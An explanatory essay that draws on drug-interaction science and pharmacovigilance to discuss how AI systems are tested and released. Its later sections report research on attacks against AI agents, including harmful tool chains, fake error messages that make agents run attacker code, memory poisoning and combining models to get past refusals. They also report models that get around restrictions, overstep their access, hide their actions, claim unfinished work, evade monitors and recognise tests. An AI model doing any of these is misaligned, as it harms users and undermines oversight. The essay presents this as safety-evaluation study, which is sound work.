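St John's wort, a plant people take for mild depression, has a good safety record when taken alone. *Clinical relevance of St. John's wort drug interactions revisited* (Nicolussi, Drewe and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 3,250 patients in which 2.4 per cent reported side effects, most often stomach trouble and allergic reactions. The serious danger comes from its effect on other medicines.

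Hyperforin, a compound in St John's wort, binds to a receptor called PXR. Most receptors of this type recognise a narrow range of molecules, but PXR has a large, round pocket that accepts many different ones. *The nuclear pregnane X receptor* describes it as a general sensor for toxins that dissolve poorly in water. When hyperforin occupies the pocket, PXR attaches to DNA near the CYP3A4 gene, and the cell makes more of the CYP3A4 enzyme. It also makes more P-glycoprotein, a pump that pushes drugs back out of the gut wall. This response protects the body against poisons, but it also removes medicines. In *St John's Wort induces intestinal P-glycoprotein/MDR1 and intestinal and hepatic CYP3A4* (2000), eight healthy men took the herb for 14 days. Afterwards their exposure to digoxin, a heart drug that the pump removes, was 18 per cent lower, measured as the concentration in the blood added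 up over time.

The effect on the HIV drug indinavir was much larger. Stephen Piscitelli and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave eight healthy volunteers indinavir alone, then St John's wort alone for two weeks, then both together. Indinavir levels fell in every volunteer, by 49 to 99 per cent, according to the NIH Clinical Center's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2002). *Indinavir concentrations and St John's wort* (2000) reports that average exposure to the drug fell by 57 per cent, and the average level eight hours after a dose fell by 81 per cent. Levels this low could let the virus become resistant to the drug. The trial had no comparison group that took indinavir twice without the herb, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop in all eight people.

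*Acute heart transplant rejection due to Saint John's wort* (Ruschitzka, Meier and colleagues, 2000), published in the same issue of the *Lancet*, describes two heart-transplant patients who were stable on cyclosporine until they started taking 900 milligrams of St John's wort a day. Cyclosporine, a compound from a soil fungus, keeps the immune system from attacking a transplanted organ. The patients' cyclosporine levels fell, and biopsies showed rejection. The levels recovered when they stopped taking the herb. Two cases are weak evidence by themselves, but doctors saw much the same thing in kidney and liver transplant patients, and the PXR mechanism explains it.

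People had used St John's wort for centuries without anyone noticing this problem. One reason may be that the product had changed. Nicolussi and colleagues report that older extracts usually contained 0.5 to 2 per cent hyperforin, because the compound breaks down easily. In the late 1990s some manufacturers raised the hyperforin content to 4 or 5 per cent, believing it was one of the main active ingredients. The first reports of serious interactions appeared at about the same time. Indinavir was also a new drug then, so the timing alone proves little. But Nicolussi and colleagues list seven studies of products that supplied at most 3.5 milligrams of hyperforin a day, compared with about 40 in a typical high-hyperforin product. None of the seven found an interaction that mattered to patients.

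This interaction also shows why the choice of marker compound matters. *Dangerous Liaisons* blamed the interaction on hypericin, another ingredient of the plant. Swiss researchers later tested several commercial extracts and found that their effect on PXR rose with the amount of hyperforin, not hypericin. Hypericin would therefore be a poor marker for this risk. A German analysis of 33 products found that hyperforin content ranged from less than 0.5 to 13 milligrams per tablet or capsule.

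St John's wort can also cause pharmacodynamic interactions. Like many antidepressants, it seems to slow the removal of the signalling chemical serotonin, and some people who took it with one of these drugs have developed serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity.

### How researchers discovered the grapefruit effect

Grapefruit juice affects CYP3A4 in the opposite direction, which researchers discovered by accident. In 1989 a Canadian team was testing whether alcohol interacts with felodipine, a blood pressure drug, and used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of the alcohol. *Drug Bioavailability Enhancing Agents of Natural Origin (Bioenhancers)* recounts that felodipine levels were higher than expected. In a follow-up test, one volunteer's blood level of felodipine was more than five times as high with the juice as with water.

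Grapefruit juice permanently disables CYP3A4 in the wall of the small intestine, where the enzyme normally destroys much of the felodipine before it reaches the blood. The juice did not have the same effect on injected felodipine, which bypasses the gut. Orange juice had no marked effect, so the team would have missed the interaction if it had used orange juice instead. Researchers have since documented or predicted the grapefruit effect for more than 85 drugs, according to *Coffee inhibition of CYP3A4 in vitro was not translated to a grapefruit‐like pharmacokinetic interaction clinically*.

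### Calculating the size of an interaction

Pharmacologists can often estimate how much one drug will raise the level of another. Lee, Beers and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of CYP-Mediated Drug Interactions*, give the usual formula for a drug that blocks an enzyme reversibly:

exposure ratio = 1 / (fm/(1 + I/Ki) + 1 − fm)

The exposure ratio is a patient's exposure to the affected drug with the blocker, divided by the exposure without it. Here fm is the fraction of the affected drug that the body removes through the blocked enzyme. I is the concentration of the blocker, and Ki is its inhibition constant, which is lower for a more potent blocker.

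The formula follows from how the body clears a drug. The enzyme normally accounts for a fraction fm of the clearance, and the blocker divides that part by 1 + I/Ki. Other routes account for the remaining 1 − fm and continue at their normal rate. Adding the two parts gives the new clearance as a fraction of the old one, and exposure rises by the inverse of that fraction. If fm is 0.9 and I/Ki is 9, the enzyme's part drops from 0.9 to 0.09. Adding the 0.1 from other routes gives 0.19, so exposure rises by a factor of 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

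A fivefold rise uses up most of an ordinary safety margin, reducing a margin of 30, for example, to less than 6. The size of the rise depends heavily on fm. If the enzyme handled only half of the drug, the same blocker would raise exposure by a factor of 1.8, and even a perfect blocker could only double it. A drug that leaves the body by several routes is therefore usually safer to combine with others.

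### How many tests are needed

Zittrain, who sees unexplained drugs as a form of intellectual debt, argues that the number of tests needed to find bad interactions must grow exponentially as such drugs multiply. This is true if every combination could hold its own surprise. Twenty products form 190 pairs, but more than a million combinations of two or more. If most interactions involve a few shared enzymes, however, the tests grow only in proportion to the number of products:

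| Products | Pairs | Combinations of two or more | Tests against seven enzymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | 280 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion | 560 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1,400 |

The last column counts two tests for each product with each enzyme, one for whether the enzyme breaks down the product and one for whether the product changes the enzyme's activity. With fewer than 29 products, testing every pair of products would take fewer tests. But laboratory enzyme tests are much cheaper than trials that give pairs of drugs to people, and they also help predict interactions with drugs not yet invented.

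*Quantitative prediction of intravenous drug interactions caused by cytochromes P450 inhibitors* describes a method for predicting interactions from the share of each affected drug that a given enzyme removes and the strength of each blocker of that enzyme. With one number for each drug and each blocker, 40 numbers would be enough to predict the interactions in all 400 pairings of twenty drugs with twenty blockers. *Analysis of Clinical Drug-Drug Interaction Data To Predict Magnitudes of Uncharacterized Interactions* extends a similar method to HIV drugs, including pairs that nobody had tested.

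The shortcut requires knowing something about how the body removes a drug, but not how the drug works. Although modafinil's mechanism is unknown, for example, its label warns that it can make hormonal contraceptives less effective because it increases the activity of CYP3A4. Zittrain is therefore too pessimistic about how fast the number of tests must grow. But he also says that many interactions are discovered only after a drug is on the market, and the history of cerivastatin supports this.

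### The international guideline

Regulators in Europe and the United States adopted a common version of this approach in 2024. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024) says that clinical testing of all possible combinations "is not feasible". The FDA replaced its 2020 guidance with M12 that August.

Under M12, a company finds out how the body removes its drug, usually by giving volunteers a dose and tracking where all of it goes. If one enzyme handles at least 25 per cent of the removal, the company generally runs a trial with an index inhibitor, a drug known to block that enzyme strongly and predictably. If the index inhibitor makes no difference, the company can assume that other blockers of the enzyme won't either.

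The company also checks whether its drug could affect other drugs. It tests the drug against seven CYP enzymes and nine transporters, proteins that carry drugs into or out of cells. It also exposes liver cells from at least three donors to the drug to see whether they start making more of certain enzymes, which is how St John's wort interacts with other drugs. The company can normally rule out reversible blocking of an enzyme if Ki is more than 50 times the highest free concentration of its drug in patients' blood. I/Ki is then below 0.02, so exposure to another drug would rise by less than 2 per cent even if the body relied entirely on that enzyme to clear it.

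These laboratory tests can give false alarms. Coffee blocks CYP3A4 in the laboratory, but volunteers who drank it did not show an interaction like grapefruit's. A false alarm leads a company to run an unnecessary trial, which is much less serious than missing a real interaction. M12's larger weakness is that it leaves out pharmacodynamic interactions and most effects of food. The European Medicines Agency also acknowledges that results are hard to extend from one drug to another when transporters are involved.

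### Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil

Bayer's cholesterol drug cerivastatin seemed unlikely to interact seriously with other drugs. Two enzymes, CYP2C8 and CYP3A4, break it down, so pharmacologists expected that if another drug blocked one enzyme, the other would compensate. Some doctors prescribed it with gemfibrozil, which lowers other fats in the blood. Some patients who took both developed rhabdomyolysis, in which muscle breaks down and releases proteins that can damage the kidneys. By the time Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001, the FDA had received reports of 31 deaths from rhabdomyolysis among Americans taking it. Twelve of those who died had also been taking gemfibrozil.

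David Graham and colleagues (2004) estimated the risk from the records of 252,460 patients on cholesterol drugs. Among people who took cerivastatin with gemfibrozil or a related drug, about one in ten would be hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis per year of treatment. The figure was about one in 1,900 for cerivastatin alone and one in 23,000 for three other statins. These estimates are rough because they rest on 24 cases in total. They show that cerivastatin was riskier than the other three statins even by itself, but the combination was far more dangerous than the separate risks would suggest.

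In 2002 Janne Backman and colleagues in Finland gave gemfibrozil and cerivastatin to ten healthy volunteers and found that gemfibrozil raised exposure to cerivastatin 5.6-fold on average. Blocking one enzyme is unlikely to explain so large a rise. Suppose the enzyme CYP2C8 removes 60 per cent of cerivastatin. Blocking it completely would raise exposure by a factor of only 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. But gemfibrozil also blocks a transporter that carries cerivastatin into the liver cells where the enzymes are. *Mechanistic in vitro studies indicate that the clinical drug–drug interactions*, a paper on HIV drugs and another statin, explains that the exposure ratios multiply when a drug blocks separate steps like these. A further factor of about 2.2 from the transporter would therefore account for the 5.6-fold rise.

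Laboratory tests of gemfibrozil itself also understated the problem, because the drug blocks CYP2C8 only weakly. The liver converts it into gemfibrozil glucuronide, which permanently disables the enzyme, but researchers did not report this until 2006. Gemfibrozil can also damage muscle on its own, so the interaction with statins was probably partly pharmacodynamic.

M12 addresses several of these failures. Companies should now generally test a breakdown product if patients' exposure to it is at least a quarter of their exposure to the drug and it makes up at least 10 per cent of the drug-related material in the blood. They should also check for blocking that gets stronger with time, and consider what happens when a drug affects an enzyme and a transporter together. M12 also suggests trials of drugs that patients are likely to take together. That would have been the simplest safeguard for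 cerivastatin, since a short trial in ten people was enough to reveal the interaction. The shortcut should help narrow down which combinations to test in people, but the most common ones should still be tested.

### Botanicals with many constituents

The formula uses one concentration and one Ki, but each compound in a botanical extract has its own concentration and its own Ki for each enzyme. Some compounds may block an enzyme while others make the body produce more of it, and the balance can differ between brands. Even the careful studies of St John's wort used whole extracts, so they cannot always separate hyperforin's effect from that of the other ingredients.

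In 2015 the NIH set up a Center of Excellence for Natural Product Drug Interaction Research, led from Washington State University, to develop better ways to choose and test such combinations. One of its studies, by James Nguyen and colleagues (2021), shows how wrong predictions can be. The researchers tested an extract of goldenseal, a North American herb, on cells containing drug transporters. Standard calculations predicted that the extract would block the transporters that handle the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin. The team then gave 16 healthy volunteers a "cocktail" of drugs, each showing the activity of a different enzyme or group of transporters.

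Goldenseal had no effect on rosuvastatin. It raised exposure to the sedative midazolam by 43 per cent, as the team had expected from earlier work on CYP3A4. But it lowered exposure to the diabetes drug metformin by 23 per cent, which the calculations had not predicted. The herb seems to have reduced how much metformin the gut absorbed. That drop could matter to people with diabetes. A laboratory screen alone would have been wrong about both rosuvastatin and metformin.

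Doctors also have to know what their patients are taking, because predicting an interaction can't help a patient whose doctor doesn't know about one of the products. In a survey at the NIH's HIV clinic, about 10 per cent of patients had used St John's wort. Piscitelli pointed out that people often don't mention herbal products to their doctors because they expect disapproval.

### AI components that fail together

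Most AI products are combinations too. The model may use tools such as a web browser, consult notes from earlier conversations, read text that other models wrote, or pass work to other agents (models that take actions to carry out tasks). Safeguards are also components, and in Anthropic's audit of Fable 5.1 they made the product slightly worse than the main model alone.

Jing-Jing Li and colleagues (2025) studied harmful combinations of tools in *STAC: When Innocent Tools Form Dangerous Chains to Jailbreak LLM Agents*. Deleting old backups and clearing out a database are both routine jobs, but an agent that does one after the other may destroy the only copy of the data. The researchers used software to chain together tool calls that each looked harmless, check that the full chain did damage, and write a series of requests that would lead an agent through it. This produced 483 cases. Most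 of the agents they tested, including one based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed the harmful chain more than 90 per cent of the time. The result shows that checking each action separately is a weak safeguard, but the rate does not measure how often ordinary use goes wrong, because the researchers designed the cases to succeed.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Harold Triedman, Rishi Jha and Vitaly Shmatikov tested teams in which a coordinating agent gave work to specialists, such as one that read web pages and one that ran programs. The researchers planted a fake error message with instructions for fixing the error. The reading agent passed the message on, the coordinator treated it as a real problem, and the agent that ran programs ran the attacker's. When the agents used GPT-4o, attacks through web pages succeeded in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending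 on the type of coordinator. Attacks could succeed even when the individual agents refused harmful requests and did not follow instructions hidden in text.

An attacker can also combine models from different companies. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt reported in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025) that neither Claude 3 Opus nor the weaker Llama 2 70B produced code with a requested security flaw more than 3 per cent of the time, because Claude tended to refuse and Llama lacked the skill. When the researchers had Claude write ordinary code and Llama add the flaw, the combination succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic could not have found this by testing Claude alone, because Claude's part was harmless.

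Combinations can fail without an attacker. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, with the same tools and the same limit on how much they could write. Teams with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than single agents on financial analysis, which is easy to divide up. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than single agents. Errors also multiplied far more when agents worked independently than when a coordinator checked their work. These are failures of competence rather than safety, but they show that adding good components can make a system worse.

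Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the exact rates are out of date. Testing each model alone still has the same weakness, because a better score for one model leaves its combinations with other models untested.

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluators should follow effects from one component to the next. They imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model responds accordingly. The passing complaint ends up as a formal report to the employer, although every component did roughly what its makers intended.

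An audit of the model alone would miss this, and an audit of the finished chatbot might detect it but not show which step caused it. Neumann and Singh add that each company usually sees only the components it controls, much as a doctor may not know about a patient's herbal tablets. Components are even harder to track when agents choose their own tools, since the list can change during a task. The paper reports no experiments or failure rates, so it does not show how common such cascades are. But the tests of tools and agents support its main point that safe components do not guarantee a safe system.

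### Whether AI has anything like shared enzymes

A shortcut for vetting AI combinations would work only if a few shared features accounted for most of the harmful ones. Nobody has shown that such features exist. By analogy with drugs, the most likely candidates are permissions, shared memory and common base models, but this is an inference.

Permissions are the most promising thing to label. The programmer Simon Willison argued in 2025 that an agent is easy to exploit if it has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. An attacker can hide instructions in the text that make the agent send out the data. Later that year Meta published a similar rule, under which an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three such properties. A developer could label twenty tools by answering three yes-or-no questions about each, and rule out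 many dangerous combinations without running any of them. The labels would miss some dangers, such as an agent deleting the backups and then the database, which requires neither private data nor untrusted text.

Shared memory can carry harm between people who never interact. Shen Dong and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user could plant misleading records in an agent's memory just by asking it carefully worded questions. These attempts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on average, and the agent often followed the false reasoning when other users later asked about related subjects. Testers could therefore check what each component writes to memory and how much it relies on what it reads there.

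Components built on the same base model may fail in the same way. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make more similar errors, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A second model checking the first one's work may therefore miss many of its mistakes. Hidden traits also pass more easily through training data between models that started from the same weights.

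All three candidates are much cruder than an enzyme. Pharmacologists can measure Ki and calculate how large an interaction will be, but a permission label shows only that one is possible. The main enzymes are also the same few proteins in nearly everyone, while developers keep inventing new ways to connect models.

AI developers can test combinations with few test runs because they can switch many components on and off at once, an option drug researchers mostly lack. For a product with twenty optional components, eight carefully chosen configurations can cover every pair in all four states: both on, both off, and each one on without the other. Software engineers have long used this method. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2004 that one or two conditions were enough to trigger 70 to 97 per cent of the failures they studied in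 several kinds of software, and that no failure needed more than six.

Those were conventional programs, which usually do the same thing every time. An AI model's behavior varies from run to run, so a tester would have to repeat each configuration many times. Some harmful chains also depend on the order an agent uses its tools, and switching tools on and off does not control that order. The method would be a good first check for pairs that often fail. Developers could then spend most of their effort on realistic tests of the combinations customers use.

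## Finding rare harms and releasing in stages

A trial can miss a harm because too few people took the drug. Trials large enough to find every rare harm would be slow and very expensive, so drug companies and regulators rely partly on watching patients after approval. AI developers can run far more tests than a drug company can, but their products also get far more use, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen every day.

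### What a trial of 1,500 people can miss

Suppose a drug seriously harms a fraction p of the people who take it. Each person escapes harm with probability 1 − p, so n people all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An international guideline suggests how many people a company should test. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that do not threaten their lives. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) expects about 1,500 people to take such a drug before approval, including those who take it only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take it for six months, and 100 for a year. The formula gives these chances of seeing at least one case:

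| People treated | Harm to 1 in 100 | Harm to 1 in 1,000 | Harm to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 45% | 6% |
| 1,500 | over 99.9% | 78% | 14% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The same formula shows how common a harm could still be if nobody in the trial suffered it. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of no cases in the trial. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A trial of 1,500 people with no cases is therefore compatible with a rate of 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company would need a trial of about 30,000 people with no cases.

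Under the guideline, trials are not expected to measure harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. It notes that even if 100 people show no harm after a year, the true rate could still be up to 3 per cent. It calls for more people or longer treatment if animal studies or related drugs suggest a delayed harm, or if the drug's benefit is small. Japan accepted as few as 500 people because it required surveillance after approval.

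The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 150 of the 1,500 people are over 75, the rate in that age group could still be as high as 2 per cent despite a clean result. When a trial reports no events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were. A trial of pergolide, for example, would have missed most leaking heart valves unless researchers had scanned the patients' hearts.

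Harms that also have other causes are harder to detect. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. The rule of three would put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none of these patients had any. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a group even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Comparisons can require very large groups. If a drug raised the rate of heart attacks from 10 to 11 in 1,000, a trial would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

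### Random samples and deliberate searches

Suppose a developer checked 2,300 sessions drawn at random from real use, about as many as in Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview, and found no failures. The true failure rate could still be 3/2,300, or about 0.13 per cent. At a million sessions a day, that would be about 1,300 failures daily.

The cost of ruling out rare events rises quickly if each test is expensive. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician, applies the rule of three to misuse. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 well-funded groups could get dangerous help from its model, a developer would need about 3,000 groups to try and fail. If each attempt cost $1 million, the study would cost $3 billion.

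Audits avoid this problem by searching for failures instead of sampling at random. An audit of 2,300 sessions may therefore find a failure that would occur once in a million sessions of ordinary use.

But if a model deceives the user in 5 per cent of audit sessions, that does not mean it will deceive 5 per cent of customers, because customers rarely create the situations that the audit creates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated searches in general, which show where and how a model fails but not how likely the failure is. A clean audit does not justify the 0.13 per cent figure either, because that figure assumes random sampling. Auditors can also search in the wrong places and miss a fairly common failure.

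### Forecasting failures from small samples

Several groups have tried to estimate the rates of failures that are too rare to observe directly. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 still has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how testers can measure this probability for each question in a small sample, then forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

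The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest questions, the score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions gets a harmful answer 0.1 per cent of the time, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one 1 per cent of the time. The base-10 logarithm goes from −3 to −2, so the factor is two-thirds. Two-thirds of −2 is −1.33, which gives a forecast of 4.6 per cent for 10,000 questions. The forecast for 100,000 is 13 per cent.

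Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that.

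The method did better on multiple-choice questions that gave a model the chance to seek power or avoid being shut down, with an average error of 5 percentage points. That error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the small sample contained no instructions that made the model favour the bad answer.

To save money, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues found a cheaper way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They steer the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct for how much more likely it was than the real model to give each answer. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10 per cent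 of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely from the real model. In 500 samples, testers would see about 50 harmful answers from the unsafe version, but probably none from the real model. Counting each of the 50 as a thousandth of an answer gives an estimate of 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000, for the real model.

These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The ordinary samples also showed that asking once can miss harmful answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but to 74 per cent at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues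 tested it only on fairly small models that answered a single message without reasoning first.

The results of both methods apply to real use only if the questions are realistic. OpenAI can draw such questions from its users' past conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used these rates as forecasts. After the release of GPT-5.4, they compared the forecasts with the rates in real use.

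The simulation's forecasts were useful but uneven. Across several releases, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst miss was on how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they may be able to fix.

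Replaying real conversations also makes models less likely to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each type of conventional test. It labelled only 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before release.

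Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked, which was a large part of the problem with Mythos Preview.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable during training that the company worried about damage to its own systems. For the first time, Anthropic limited a model to a small group of testers during a 24-hour review.

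Staff from several teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They ran a large behavioural audit, then a version that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They replayed a week of requests that employees had made to earlier coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the findings before allowing wider use.

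The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning the model did not seem to consistently pursue aims of its own. The model refused to help steal the weights or keys, even under pressure. But the testers also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not. They recommended going ahead, and the company did.

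Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only afterwards, when it monitored the model in real work. When something blocked a task, early versions occasionally got around restrictions or used access that nobody had meant to give them. In a few cases they hid what they had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. The review's main finding may therefore have been right, but the review had not shown how much damage a model without hidden goals could do.

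Anthropic gives three reasons for the miss. As in the regular audits, the investigator model had trouble faking very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that testers would have needed many such sessions to find them. Limiting access to a few people made the test safer, but those people tried fewer kinds of work than the whole staff later did. The 24-hour deadline encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

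Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single outputs from the model), and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. A random sample of 2,300 completions would have had at most a 21 per cent chance of including an example of the first and at most a 0.5 per cent chance of including an example of the second. A search can have a better chance of finding such behaviour than random sampling, but only if it recreates the conditions that lead to it.

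Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models. It describes the review as a coarse check for the most acute dangers, and intends to practice it on earlier snapshots and run more tests inside the tools its staff use. The review is worth a day's delay because it would probably have caught a model that readily stole cryptographic keys. But passing is only weak evidence that a model is free of rarer or subtler problems, so a model that passes should be used only with monitoring.

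OpenAI's work on simulation may help with long sessions. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 of OpenAI's own coding sessions, with another model imitating the software tools. When that model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and similar information, a judge model could not tell the simulation from the real session. Without this information, the simulation fooled the judge only 11.6 per cent of the time.

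### Restricted release

Starting a drug trial with a few people limits the damage from an unknown harm only if researchers wait for evidence before giving the drug to more. In a London trial in 2006, doctors gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. All six became critically ill. European regulators now advise leaving enough time between the first volunteers' doses to see how each person reacts.

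Restrictions can continue after approval, as they did for natalizumab, an antibody for multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and its makers suspended sales three months later because some patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. A re-examination of about 3,100 trial participants found three cases, or roughly 1 in 1,000. In 2006 the FDA let the drug return, provided that only registered doctors prescribed it and they checked every patient for signs of the infection at fixed intervals.

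Monitoring during wider use then showed which patients were most at risk, which the trials could not. By 2012, there had been 212 cases among about 100,000 patients worldwide, enough for Gary Bloomgren and colleagues to identify three risk factors. One was having antibodies in the blood that show past exposure to the virus responsible. They estimated the risk at less than 1 in 10,000 for patients without the antibodies and about 1 in 90 for those with all three risk factors. Doctors could then steer the patients at highest risk towards other drugs.

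Anthropic also widened access to its Mythos-class models in steps. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners that maintain important software, and its terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Each step could reveal different problems:

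| Stage | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour review, February | Blatant misconduct in simulated or replayed tasks | Rare failures in long, real tasks |
| Monitored use by Anthropic's staff, from 24 February | Reckless behaviour in real work, and roughly how often it happens | Misuse by hostile users |
| Selected partners, April | Failures on other organisations' systems | Effects on ordinary users, since the partners did only security work |
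| Public release with safeguards, June | Attempts at misuse, harmless requests that the safeguards block, and much rarer failures | Slow harm to users, and harm that nobody reports |

Natalizumab was the same drug in the trials and afterwards, but Fable 5 was not the model that the partners had used in April, so their experience was only partial evidence about the June release. The reasons for restricting access also differed. The FDA was protecting patients from the drug, while Anthropic was mainly worried that attackers could use the model to harm other people, and it wanted to give defenders time to fix their software first.

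### What a stage needs to count as a test

Releasing a product to a few people first limits the harm it can do, but developers will not learn much from this unless they decide beforehand what they want to find out. Williams and colleagues, for example, registered their hypotheses publicly and said they would measure real use from 7 to 21 days after the release of GPT-5.4. They calculated that their sample would reveal any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies, assuming their audit noticed anything that happened at least ten times. They revised their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the results.

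Developers also need to monitor use and count how much they have monitored. Anthropic says that small-scale use of Mythos Preview by outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents caused by the model's conduct. It does not say how many sessions this covered, so readers cannot apply the rule of three. Partners may also have missed some incidents or not reported them. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, a developer needs about 60,000 sessions with no detected failures, instead of 30,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

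A model might also behave well because it expects to be caught. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that a model with harmful goals could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months, even after public release. Anthropic thinks its earlier models were very unlikely to do this, because they were not good enough at hiding such goals to avoid revealing them at some point. It gives that argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger jump in ability than previous releases.

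A developer should decide in advance which results would make it pause or withdraw the model. Otherwise it can explain away each incident, especially if customers already depend on the product. For example, it could require 30,000 fully monitored sessions with partners before a public release. After any severe incident, it would pause, find the cause, and then restart the count. The right number of sessions depends on how bad the failure would be and how many people will use the model.

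*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* likens the public testing of chatbots to a phase 4 study, which follows a drug after approval, but most public releases are less rigorous than that. The methoxyflurane study had a planned number of patients, a comparison group and a threshold for investigating liver problems, whereas a developer can release a chatbot without any of these.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can easily stop a release, as OpenAI did with the overly agreeable GPT-4o update. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so it has to complete any staged testing before publishing.

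## Monitoring after release

Monitoring after release is meant to catch the harms that testing missed. Pharmacovigilance usually starts with reports from patients, doctors and drug companies. Analysts code the reports, search them for unusual pairs of drug and event, and judge whether the drug caused the event. The regulator then decides whether to add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it. AI developers often have much better records of what their products did, but they have no shared system for reporting harm and comparing cases.

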